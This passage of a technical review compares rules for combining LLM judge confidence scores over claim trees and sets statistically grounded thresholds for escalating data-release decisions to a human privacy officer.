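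| Rule | EnterpriseOps-Gym (192 runs): ECE | AUROC | SWE-Smith (187 runs): ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Learned belief propagation | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Geometric mean over all leaves | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean at every node | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
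| Arithmetic mean | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Maximum | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

Among the rules that need no labelled data, the product was the best calibrated on both benchmarks, and the minimum had about twice the product's error. This means the minimum's scores were too high, since the product's scores are lower and would have had the larger error if the minimum's had been too low.

On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the minimum ranked runs better than the product by 0.05 AUROC. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because with 192 runs an AUROC near 0.70 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, and the three runs of each task are not fully independent. The SWE-Smith results don't help to choose between the two rules, since every rule ranked those runs only slightly better than chance.

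The product can be better calibrated and still rank runs worse because it depends on the number of leaves. For a tree with n leaves, the product is the nth power of the leaves' geometric mean. If every tree had the same number of leaves, the two rules would rank the runs identically and have equal AUROCs. The gap between the product's AUROC of 0.67 and the geometric mean's 0.72 therefore comes entirely from differences in the number of leaves. For example, a tree with ten leaves at 0.95 has a product of 0.60, which ranks it below a tree with three leaves at 0.87, whose product is 0.66. The geometric mean and the minimum both rank the ten-leaf tree higher.

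A longer tree should score lower if each extra leaf is a further requirement, but not if the model has only spelled out one requirement in more detail or added one that the task never had. Multiplying many leaves can therefore bring the average score down to a realistic level while adding noise to the ranking. For the office's root, which has two children, the choice between product and minimum hardly matters. With 0.85 for the OR, the product is 0.81 and the minimum is 0.85.

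The arithmetic mean ranked runs as well as the minimum did, which critics of averaging would not expect. If every leaf were a strict requirement, a single low score should count for more than it does in an average. One explanation is that many leaves were not strict requirements.

### Threshold or review budget

The better rule depends on how the office uses the root score. If it releases every file that scores 0.80 or more because it will accept a 20% chance of error on a borderline file, then a score of 0.80 must correspond to an 80% chance of being correct. Calibration therefore matters for this use, and these results favour the product.

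King and colleagues measure this kind of decision directly, with a score that averages over all thresholds t. Accepting a correct result earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses t / (1 − t) points, and accepting nothing earns 0. At a threshold of 0.80, one wrong acceptance cancels out four correct ones. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the product averaged 0.08 and the minimum −0.07, so following the minimum was worse than never accepting a result. On SWE-Smith, the product averaged 0.29 and the minimum 0.17.

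If the privacy officer can instead check fifty files a month, only the order of the scores matters, so the minimum or either geometric mean would be reasonable. These rules would also be reasonable if the office sets its threshold from how past files with each score turned out, because the threshold then doesn't have to be a probability.

### Whether the product offsets overconfident leaves

Multiplying the leaf confidences can give an accurate confidence at the root even when the judge overstates every leaf. Suppose ten conditions joined by AND always hold or fail together, and hold 60% of the time. If the judge gives each condition a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.60, the product is still about 0.60, which is the correct confidence for the root.

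The benchmarks mark only whole runs as successes or failures, so King and colleagues could not check the leaves directly. Two of their other results suggest that at least some offsetting occurs.

Temperature scaling, which adjusts scores using a single number fitted on the development runs, cut the ECE of Qwen's direct scores on EnterpriseOps-Gym from 0.49 to 0.16, and that of the trees from 0.13 to 0.07. This closed most of the gap between the two methods, and the result on SkillsBench was similar. Much of the tree's advantage on these benchmarks came from lowering scores that were generally too high, which an office with labelled cases can do without a tree. On SWE-Bench Verified, temperature scaling made both methods slightly worse.

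The other comes from the trees built by GPT-5.6 Sol. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, their root scores averaged 0.15, although the agents succeeded 39% of the time. Qwen's averaged 0.39, almost exactly right. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had drafted the better trees, according to the three LLMs that checked a sample of 300:

| Check | Trees by Qwen-3.8 27B | Trees by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claims together cover their parent (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67–82% | 92–99% |
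| Each sub-claim is required (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | 42–64% | 65–80% |
| Restated claim keeps its meaning (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | 14–48% | 37–74% |

Each range runs from the strictest of the three checkers to the most lenient. If the product were accurate because it matches the way requirements combine, better trees should have made it more accurate. It seems more likely that errors in Qwen's trees partly cancelled out, since missing requirements and generous leaf scores raise the root's score, while unnecessary requirements lower it. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have scored its leaves too strictly, which the published averages can't rule out. In either case, the root's calibration may not carry over when an office replaces its judge with a stronger model.

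King and colleagues did not recalibrate the minimum or the means, which would be worth trying wherever labelled cases exist. An office could choose the rule that ranks cases best and then correct its scores without changing their order, instead of relying on the product to lower the scores by the right amount.

Learned belief propagation, which Bairu Hou and colleagues published in 2025, corrects the scores inside the tree. It treats the truth of each claim as hidden and the LLM's score as evidence about it. The method needs labelled claims to estimate how often the LLM gives a particular score to true claims and to false ones. Suppose the LLM gives 0.95 to 80% of true claims and to 40% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, a claim that scores 0.95 has a 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.40) = 0.67 probability of being true. The method then combines these probabilities across the tree, using the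 logical relations between claims. In the comparison by King and colleagues, it was the best calibrated rule on SWE-Smith, with an ECE of 0.07, but on EnterpriseOps-Gym its ECE of 0.25 was almost twice that of the plain product.

### Training leaf scores through a rule

The clearest evidence of offsetting comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model to solve mathematics problems in steps and to state its confidence in each step. The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so software combined the step scores into one score p, by either the product or the minimum, and rewarded the model according to:

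reward = 2pv − p²

Here v is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. Training therefore pushes the combined score towards q, but the reward does not determine how to divide the doubt between the steps.

With the product, a wrong ten-step solution can have a score of 0.80 on every step, because 0.80¹⁰ is 0.11. With the minimum, the model can only reach 0.11 by giving that score to at least one step, so it has an incentive to single out the weakest one. Wu and colleagues tested both versions on 100 very hard competition problems, with GPT-5 judging the individual steps. They measured calibration with a smoothed form of ECE:

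| Rule used in training | Whole solution: calibration error | Whole solution: AUROC | Single steps: calibration error | Single steps: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Minimum | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

The product gave better scores for whole solutions, and the minimum gave better scores for single steps. Wu and colleagues report that the step scores trained with the product were often overconfident. They also report that errors within a solution tended to occur together, which violates the product's assumption of independence.

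For the research office, this matters if the privacy officer sees the leaf scores. A product of 0.60 could be a fair estimate for the file even if every leaf score is too high, and the officer would be misled about which leaf to doubt. The evidence is indirect, because most LLM judges have not been trained this way and their leaf scores are the same whichever rule the software applies afterwards. Scoring the steps separately added detail but did not improve the overall estimate, since a version of the model that gave one score for the whole solution did about as well as the product, with a calibration error of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.90.

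### When the number of leaves varies

Leaf count also affects scores in *Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2026), a system that answers multiple-choice questions. It turns each possible answer into a claim, splits the claim into smaller ones and scores them against evidence such as documents or video. Sanders and Van Durme describe a method that multiplies conditional scores, following the chain rule, but they found that it lowered the scores of answers with more leaves. If "the hurricane affected Barbuda, Cuba and Haiti" is split into three leaves that each score 0.90, the answer scores 0.73, while a rival answer that names one island scores 0.90.

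Sanders and Van Durme multiplied leaf scores only on a set of school science questions, where the answers had similar numbers of leaves. They averaged the scores on questions about television episodes, where the numbers varied, because one answer in a multiple-choice test is right by design and having more leaves is no reason to doubt it. Bonsai got 87.7% of the science questions and 65.5% of the television questions right. These figures can't be used to compare the two rules, because each rule was applied to a different set of questions.

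Sanders and Van Durme also compared both rules with a third option, in which GPT-4o reads all the leaves and their scores and picks an answer. Accuracy rose to 95.6% and 68.8%. They suggest that GPT-4o accounts for tree size and for links between leaves, though this makes the method somewhat less transparent. GPT-4o may also have answered the science questions from memory, since it got 96.0% on a standard set of such questions without using the evidence.

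The office's rule, by contrast, fixes the leaves, so every file has the same number, and a file with more requirements really is less likely to meet them all. Leaf count becomes a problem when an LLM drafts a new tree for each case and the office compares scores between cases.

### Trees that contain OR

Every node in King and colleagues' trees is either an AND or a restatement of a single claim. They therefore applied the maximum to required conditions, where nobody would recommend it. The resulting ECE of 0.59 is not evidence against taking the maximum at an OR, which is the half of the min/max rule they did not test.

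*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses something closer to an OR. To check a claim, it has an LLM write arguments for and against it. It combines the scores of the supporting arguments using the independence rule for OR, and does the same for the attacking arguments. If support is stronger, the claim's own score moves towards 1, and if the attack is stronger, it moves towards 0. The difference between the two combined scores sets the fraction of the remaining distance it moves. For example, a claim that starts at 0.50, with combined support of 0.70 and a combined attack of 0.40, moves 30% of the way to 1 and ends at 0.65.

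In the main experiments of Wadhwa and colleagues, each claim has one supporting and one attacking argument. With a single argument on each side, the independence rule and the maximum give the same number, so the results can't show which rule works better.

Their system can improve leaf scores by having a judge compare each supporting argument with each attacking one. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into strengths. Weighting these strengths equally with the judge's original scores gave a relative improvement in accuracy of about 3% over using the comparisons alone. An ordinary leaf has no opposing argument to compare it with, but an LLM could write the case for and against consent, and the judge could choose between them.

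A test on trees with AND, OR and NOT comes from Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*. Their system forecasts events in finance and politics by splitting a hypothesis, such as that buying a certain share will pay off over the next year, into smaller hypotheses. Agents research the leaves and score them. An LLM then either chooses weights for a weighted sum or writes a logical formula for each node, with the independence rule for AND and OR. The formula can also include an extra assumption to cover everything that the tree leaves out. On 736 events, these were the percentages of correct forecasts:

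| Source of leaf scores | No tree | Logical formulas | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights chosen by the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic web search | 53.9 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| Deep research agent | 63.0 | 66.3 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 71.1 |
| Agent that runs code in a notebook | 62.0 | 62.8 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 70.1 |

Logical formulas did better than no tree, but even weighted sums with random weights did as well as the formulas or better. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to noise. A weighted sum multiplies an error in a leaf by that leaf's weight, so an error of 0.10 with a weight of 0.3 adds an error of 0.03 to the parent. A product of two scores multiplies the error by the other score, so the same error becomes 0.095 if the other score is 0.95. By the same reasoning, taking the minimum would pass on the full 0.10 if the error were in the lowest-scoring leaf.

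However, a weighted sum, like a plain average, reduces the effect of real information. If the office's identifier leaf fell from 0.95 to 0.05, the root would fall by only 0.27 with a weight of 0.3. Cheng and colleagues' hypotheses are mostly reasons to expect an outcome, and a share price can rise even if one of the reasons for buying the share is false. A weighted sum suits such evidence, but not a legal requirement.

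The length of the formulas may have added to the problem. For forecasts with two options, the system scores one option and gives the other one minus that score. Four hypotheses at 0.80 under an AND multiply to 0.41, so the system would favour the other option even though each hypothesis is probably true. The trees may also have differed between methods, because the published drafting instructions call for sub-hypotheses that suit a weighted sum.

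This experiment doesn't test min/max either, because its formulas use the independence rule throughout. None of these studies compares the maximum with the independence rule at an OR with several children, which is the comparison the office would need for consent and grouping.

The office could make that comparison with its own records. If it has logged the leaf scores for past files and knows which files qualified, software can recalculate the root under every rule without calling the LLM again. It would need several hundred files, because King and colleagues had fewer than 200 runs and the difference in AUROC they found could be due to chance. It should also include files that the software released automatically, because the files sent to the privacy officer are the doubtful ones, and testing only those would distort the estimate of how each rule performs on the rest.

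## Setting the threshold for human review

The research office can release a file, refuse it or pass it to the privacy officer. The right choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that, on a single scale, wrongly releasing a file has a loss of 200, since nobody can recall published data. Wrongly refusing one has a loss of 40 for the lost research, and a review has a loss of 10 for the officer's time.

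### Cut-offs from costs

Let p be the probability that the file meets the release rule, and assume that the officer always decides correctly. The expected costs are:

release = 200 × (1 − p)
refuse = 40 × p
review = 10

Releasing costs no more than a review when 200 × (1 − p) ≤ 10, which means p is at least 0.95. Refusing costs no more than a review when 40 × p ≤ 10, which means p is at most 0.25. A review is cheapest when p is between these cut-offs.

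| p | Release | Refuse | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 180 | 4 | 10 | refuse |
| 0.60 | 80 | 24 | 10 | review |
| 0.85 | 30 | 34 | 10 | review |
| 0.98 | 4 | 39 | 10 | release |

This method is called Chow's rule after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper Li and colleagues cite for cost-based thresholds. In general, the upper cut-off is 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong yes), and the lower cut-off is (cost of a review / cost of a wrong no). If a wrongful release cost 1,000, the upper cut-off would rise to 0.99 and the lower one would stay at 0.25. With the original error costs, if a review cost more than about 33, it would never be worth its cost, and the software should release files at 0.83 or above and refuse the rest.

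Reviews are less valuable when the officer makes mistakes. If the officer gets 5% of files wrong in either direction, a review costs 10 plus 5% of the cost of the mistakes, and the range for review shrinks to 0.42 to 0.94.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that when scores are calibrated, no more complicated way of using them has a lower expected cost than two cut-offs. It also shows that, among calibrated judges, those whose scores are often close to 0 or 1 save the most. Suppose 700 of 1,000 files qualify. If a judge scores every file 0.70, every file needs a review, at a total cost of 10,000. If another calibrated judge scores 700 files 0.97 and the other 300 files 0.07, the office can decide every file automatically, and the mistakes cost about 5,040.

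The cut-offs are right only if the root score is the probability that the file qualifies. If only 80% of the files that score 0.95 qualify, releasing one has an expected cost of 40, four times the cost of a review. This kind of error can occur even when the leaves are calibrated. For example, if a file must meet ten independent conditions, each with probability 0.95, the min/max rule scores it 0.95 and releases it. Its chance of qualifying is only 0.60, so the expected cost of release is 80.

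### When the officer's time is fixed

If the officer can instead check fifty files a month and the software releases the rest, the costs no longer matter. The officer should check the fifty lowest-scoring files, so the scores only have to rank the files correctly.

If the software also refuses files, a ranking alone is no longer enough, because it doesn't show where releasing and refusing are equally risky, which is where a review is worth most. With the office's costs, that point is at a probability of 0.83. A fixed budget also doesn't limit errors, because in a month with 200 doubtful files, 150 go unchecked.

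### The combining rule moves the line

If a review costs 24 instead of 10, the upper cut-off falls from 0.95 to 0.88. With the same three leaf scores, the example file scores 0.85 under the min/max rule, so it goes to the officer, but 0.893 under the independence rule, so the software releases it. At the original cut-off, both rules send the file to the officer.

A long list of required conditions reverses the effect, because the minimum is then well above the product. An office that changes the combining rule therefore has to set the threshold again.

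### From labelled cases to an error limit

Many offices can't put a price on a privacy breach, but they can set a limit, such as allowing at most 2% of automatic releases to be wrong. They can then test whether a threshold stays within that limit on past files with known answers.

Suppose the office fixes a threshold in advance, finds 149 past files that score above it, and learns that all 149 qualified. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in 149 files would be

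0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.049

This is below 5%, so the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. With 148 files the chance would be 0.0503, which is slightly too high.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to samples with errors. It is the highest error rate at which the office would still have at least a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. To bring the bound below 2%, the office needs:

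| Errors found | Accepted files needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 0% |
| 1 | 236 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 313 | 0.6% |

Only files that score above the threshold count towards these numbers, so if 60% do, the office needs about 250 labelled files to get 149. An error limit of 1% would require 299 accepted files without an error, and a limit of 5% would require 59.

The office should check the error rates for releases and refusals separately. Suppose the software makes 1,000 automatic decisions, of which 900 are refusals, all correct, and 100 are releases, 20 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 2%, but the error rate for releases is 20%.

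An error limit can also lead to different decisions from Chow's rule, because it applies to the average error rate of the accepted files. Suppose 900 accepted files have an error rate of 0.5%, and another 100, just above the threshold, have an error rate of 12%. The average is 1.65%, which is within the limit. But releasing one of those 100 files has an expected cost of 24, so at the original costs the officer should review all 100.

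### Searching for a threshold

An office rarely knows a good threshold in advance. If it tries many on the labelled files and keeps the lowest one with an observed error rate below the limit, the true error rate will exceed the limit about half the time, because the chosen threshold may have had a low error rate on those files by chance.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced a safer search for LLM judges that pick the better of two responses. The user chooses a limit on how often the judge may disagree with people, and how confident to be that the judge keeps to it. The method then has five steps:

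1. Collect cases that people have already judged. The main experiments used 500.
2. Run the judge on each case and record its verdict and confidence.
3. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and calculate the upper bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound is within the limit, lower the threshold and repeat.
5. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

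Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing. If an office tried fifty thresholds and kept any that passed, the chance of accepting a bad one could rise well above 5%. If it instead tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. For a 2% limit at 95% confidence, the first threshold must accept at least 149 cases to be able to pass, so an office may need to start well below 0.999.

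Jung and colleagues ran this search for several judges in a row. A small model judges first, and a case moves on to a stronger model if the confidence is below that judge's threshold. If the strongest judge is also unsure, the system gives no verdict, which is where a human reviewer would take over. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data, aiming to meet the target in at least 90% of them:

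| Method | Summaries (target: 90% agreement): coverage | Splits that met the target | Chatbot replies (target: 85%): coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 90% | 42% | 95% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that looked good enough | 58% | 48% | 61% | 54% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | 56% | 91% | 63% | 91% |

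The method met its target about as often as intended, with nearly the same coverage as the naive search. The models are old, but the statistics don't depend on the model. A better confidence score mainly raises coverage. Jung and colleagues computed their score by prompting the model five times, each time with example judgements from a different simulated annotator, and averaging the probabilities. For GPT-4 on one benchmark, this cut the ECE from 0.22 to 0.10.

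Human annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time on cases the system decided and 82% of the time on cases it declined. The cases that reach a reviewer are therefore also harder for people, so the office's assumption that the reviewer is correct is least reliable for those cases.

### Later methods

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's agreement with people sometimes fell as its confidence rose. The paper treats the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* as assuming that agreement rises steadily with confidence. If the list of thresholds is fixed, the argument for fixed-sequence testing holds without this assumption. But a dip in agreement can still reduce coverage, because the search stops at the first threshold that fails, even if lower ones would pass. Jin and colleagues train a small network to rank correct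 verdicts above wrong ones by confidence, and report meeting the target more often.

A higher confidence threshold is more likely to give lower agreement when a judge has many options. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often this happened. For one Qwen model choosing the best summary, the share rose from 14% of pairs with five candidates to 34% with twenty. Their method narrows the options to a shortlist, then either picks one or escalates. A tree with a yes-or-no root doesn't have this problem, but one that sorts cases into twenty legal categories might.

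Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, need fewer labels because they offer a weaker guarantee. Their method accepts a threshold if

(errors + 1) / accepted cases ≤ limit

For a 2% limit, 50 accepted cases without an error are enough, compared with 149 under the Clopper–Pearson bound. However, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over many possible sets of labelled cases. In tests with a 10% limit, that average was 9.7% to 9.9%, so an office that sets its threshold once could easily exceed the limit. *Trust or Escalate* limits the chance of this.

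*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a second attempt before a case goes to a person. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is too low, the software searches the web, and the judge tries again with the results. Each attempt has its own threshold, and the two thresholds are set together so that the judge decides as many cases as possible within the error limit. This works well when the doubt comes from missing evidence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a small Qwen model with an error limit of 20% could decide only 5% of cases from memory, but 74% with both attempts. Asking the model to check its own verdict without new evidence raised the share from 5% to only 7%.

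The proof applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main experiments searched through every pair. The paper therefore also tests a correction that divides the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. With 1,000 labelled cases there can be a million pairs, and a 2% limit would then take 833 accepted cases without an error. The correction reduces coverage considerably:

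| Error limit | TriviaQA: uncorrected | TriviaQA: corrected | HotpotQA: uncorrected | HotpotQA: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| 15% | 91% | 64% | 49% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 93% | 74% | 30% |

The average error rate stayed within the limit even without the correction. The correction is also stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. But the uncorrected figures lack the full guarantee, and there is little coverage in either column at the low error rates a privacy office would want.

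An office can avoid most of this loss by testing fewer thresholds. If it chooses five in advance, it needs to test each at 99% confidence, which takes 228 accepted files without an error for a 2% limit. The office could also choose a threshold on half of its labelled files and test it once on the other half, where 149 accepted files without an error are enough.

### Why the threshold belongs at the root

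A tree's error rate can exceed the limit set for each of its leaves. Suppose ten leaves under an AND each have a 2% error rate among their accepted answers. Up to 20% of the releases could be wrong if the errors fall in different files, and about 18% if the errors are independent. An OR that takes the maximum can also have a higher error rate than a typical leaf, because taking the maximum favours overrated alternatives.

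Testing the root score against the correct final decision accounts for dependence between leaves, the choice of combining rule and any requirement missing from the tree. It does not show which leaf the officer should check after an escalation.

### What the guarantee assumes

The labelled files and future files must be like random draws from the same pile. A threshold fitted on hospital surveys may not suit location data from phones. The guarantee also applies only to the average across datasets, so one kind of dataset can have far more errors than the limit allows while the rest have fewer. Setting a separate threshold for each kind solves this if each has enough labels.

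The threshold also holds only while the model, prompts and tree stay the same. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* calls for new calibration after any change to the task or the judge. In King and colleagues' tests on office-software tasks, root scores from GPT-5.6 Sol were far lower on average than those from Qwen, so a threshold fitted to one model would not have worked for the other. The office should keep the same model version where the provider allows it, and refit the threshold after any change to the model, prompts or tree.

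Smaller changes may do no harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using responses from one group of chatbots and tested them on responses from another. The method still met its target in more than 90% of the splits, with slightly lower coverage. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the web searches returned largely different pages three months later, but the error rate stayed within the limit and coverage hardly changed. But neither test changed the judge.

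The labels also have to be right. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, coverage on one set of questions with a 15% error limit was 56% when another LLM decided which answers were correct, and zero when answers had to match the reference text exactly. Exact matching marked correct answers as wrong when their wording differed, which made the judge look less accurate than it was.

### Coverage and error in tests

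*Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) tests the two-cut-off design on contract clauses. A small language model scores whether a clause shows compliance with a rule. The software accepts clauses with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to a person. Atri chose the cut-offs that decided the most clauses automatically while keeping the error rate on a validation set at or below 2%.

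| Version | Coverage on test set | Error on validation set | Error on test set | Test error with no human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 98.6% | 0.17% | 1.15% | 0.90% |
| Weighted | 96.6% | 0% | 3.18% | 3.02% |

The weighted version exceeded the 2% error limit on the test set, although it had made no errors on the validation set. This was probably not bad luck if the validation set was reasonably large. With a true error rate of 3.18%, the chance of no errors in 149 accepted clauses is below 1%. The validation and test clauses probably differed in some way, and a stricter statistical bound would not have corrected for that.

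Atri acknowledges that sending some clauses to a person didn't reduce the error rate among the rest, but still sees a practical benefit in using two fixed cut-offs, because auditors can inspect and adjust them.

The overall error rate is also a poor measure here, because only about 0.6% of the clauses were compliant. Software that rejected every clause would have had an error rate of about 0.6%, lower than that of either version. As a plain classifier, the unweighted model found only 20% of the compliant clauses. When compliant clauses are this rare, an office needs separate limits for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

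The JEV tests by Li and colleagues are more informative, although the uncertain cases went to GPT-6 and not to a person. JEV judged each pair of responses in both orders, and the software averaged the probabilities. Li and colleagues fixed the threshold before looking at the test results. In the first two tests it was 0.90, and in the last two they fitted it separately to each set of cases:

| Test | Threshold | Sent to GPT-6 | JEV alone | JEV with GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
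|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 0.90 | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 0.90 | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| PPE, answers with a checkable result (400 pairs) | 0.95 | 68% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, responses from another model (170 pairs) | 0.99 | 89% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |

The combined system roughly matched GPT-6 in every test, but the savings depended on how good JEV was at the task. A human reviewer in GPT-6's place would have had to judge between a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of the pairs, depending on the test.

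The same threshold also allowed different error rates. Across the full benchmarks, JEV's accepted verdicts at 0.90 or above were wrong 1.8% of the time on RewardBench (20 of 1,130) and 5.7% on JudgeBench (7 of 123). Even the RewardBench result is not enough to guarantee an error rate below 2%, because the 95% upper bound for 20 errors in 1,130 cases is about 2.6%. Reviewers cannot correct these errors, because accepted verdicts are not sent to them.

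Li and colleagues also measured the benefit of a cautious choice of threshold. For each labelled case, they recorded whether the combined system did better than GPT-6 (1), the same (0) or worse (−1). One rule accepted a threshold if the average loss was at most two percentage points. A stricter rule required this of the lower confidence bound:

average difference − 1.645 × standard deviation / √(number of cases) ≥ −0.02

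In simulations on the benchmark pairs, the first rule picked a threshold that lost more than two points 40% to 50% of the time, however many labels it used. With about 100 labels, the stricter rule reduced this rate to about 5%, and to 0.6% with a separate threshold for each benchmark. On the labelled PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.90 lost exactly two points and passed the first rule. But the lower bound for that threshold was a loss of 4.3 points, so the stricter rule raised the threshold to 0.95.

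Pooling different kinds of cases caused the worst result. With GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, the first rule gave a threshold of 0.70 based on 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. On new pairs, that threshold gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench.

Some tasks have no useful threshold. When JEV checked general responses for hallucinations without reference text, its confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.498, about the same as chance. Raising the threshold would have sent more cases to review without making the remaining verdicts more accurate.

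### Adjusting the threshold during use

Kiyani and colleagues propose a method for cases that change over time. Every case between a lower and an upper cut-off gets a reliable check, such as a human review. The software also sends a small random share of the confident cases for checking. Without these spot checks, the office would never learn that confident decisions had started to go wrong.

The cut-offs move after each check. Suppose the office wants to release at most 2% of unfit files and spot-checks one in ten of the files above the upper cut-off. If a spot check finds an unfit file, the upper cut-off rises by a large step, because that file represents about ten unfit files. Each unfit file found below the upper cut-off lowers it by a very small step. The steps balance when about 2% of unfit files score above the cut-off. This limit is a share of all unfit files, while the earlier limit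 was a share of all releases. If 100 of 1,000 files are unfit, a 2% limit allows the office to release two of them, however many files it releases in total.

The guarantee holds even if future cases do not resemble past ones, but it is weak for a small office. With a typical step size of 0.01, one spot check in ten and 95% confidence, the error rate could still be up to 43 percentage points above the target after 1,000 unfit files. In the experiments of Kiyani and colleagues, the error rates settled much closer to their targets. On small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposed one digit at a time, 33.6% of the puzzles were solved without checks. The adaptive method solved 43.1% with 2.9 checks per puzzle, and checking every step solved 44.2% with 5.3. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores separated right from wrong answers less clearly, the adaptive method solved 60% with 2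 checks per problem, and checking every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8.

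## Choosing which judgement the reviewer checks

When a root score falls between the two cut-offs, the office can pass the whole file to the privacy officer or ask about a single leaf. An officer who reads the whole file may notice a condition missing from the tree, or a mistake in a leaf that the LLM was sure about. Checking one leaf takes less time and sometimes less expertise. For example, checking that every cell holds at least 20 people only requires counting.

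Asking about every doubtful leaf wastes much of that saving. Suppose a tree has ten leaves, and the judge is doubtful about each one in 10% of cases, independently. The share of cases with at least one doubtful leaf is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

so 65% of cases would reach a person, and many of the doubts would make no difference to the decision. Suppose the ten leaves form two alternative branches, each with five required conditions, and every leaf without a doubt is a clear yes. A case then needs a person only if both branches contain a doubt, which happens in (1 − 0.9⁵)² = 17% of cases.

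### Pivotal leaves

A leaf is pivotal if changing its answer, with the other answers fixed, changes the answer at the root. All three leaves in the office's tree are more likely to be yes than no. Only the identifier leaf is pivotal, because if either consent or grouping changes to no, the other still satisfies the OR.

A leaf can become pivotal, or stop being pivotal, when another answer changes. If grouping turned out to be a no, consent would become pivotal. A certain yes on grouping settles the OR, so nobody needs to check consent. If the officer finds names in the file, the root is a no, and doubts about consent and grouping no longer affect the result. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of research on what to test next, explains that an optimal plan stops as soon as the known answers determine the result.

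The other answers are usually uncertain too, but we can calculate the probability that a leaf is pivotal. If the leaves are independent, the identifier leaf is pivotal whenever the OR is true, which has probability 0.94. Grouping is pivotal if the file has no identifiers and the people did not consent, which has probability 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. Consent is pivotal if the file has no identifiers and the grouping leaf is false, which has probability 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.14. Reliability engineers call this probability Birnbaum importance. It equals the root's score when the leaf is certainly true minus the root's score when the leaf is certainly false. Consent has the lowest Birnbaum importance in the tree, even though it is the least certain leaf.

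The leaf with the highest Birnbaum importance is the lowest-scoring one in a plain AND and the highest-scoring one in a plain OR. In a plain OR, the officer should therefore normally check the most promising alternative first.

### One check at a threshold of 0.92

Suppose a full review costs 16. With the earlier costs of mistakes, the office should release files that score 0.92 or above and refuse those that score 0.40 or below. Assume also that the officer's answer is certain, so it replaces the leaf's score with 1 or 0. The example file starts at 0.893 under the independence rule and 0.85 under min/max, so it needs some kind of check under both rules.

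| Rule | Leaf checked | Root after a yes | Root after a no | Chance that the check settles the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Identifiers (0.95) | 0.94 | 0 | 100% |
| Independence | Consent (0.60) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 60% |
| Independence | Grouping (0.85) | 0.95 | 0.57 | 85% |
| Min/max | Identifiers (0.95) | 0.85 | 0 | 5% |
| Min/max | Consent (0.60) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 60% |
| Min/max | Grouping (0.85) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 85% |

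Under the independence rule, checking the identifiers always settles the case, even though the judge is already 95% sure about them. Under min/max, a yes from the reviewer on the identifiers changes nothing because the OR still keeps the root at 0.85. Grouping is the best leaf to check under that rule. Consent is never the best choice, although it looks the most doubtful.

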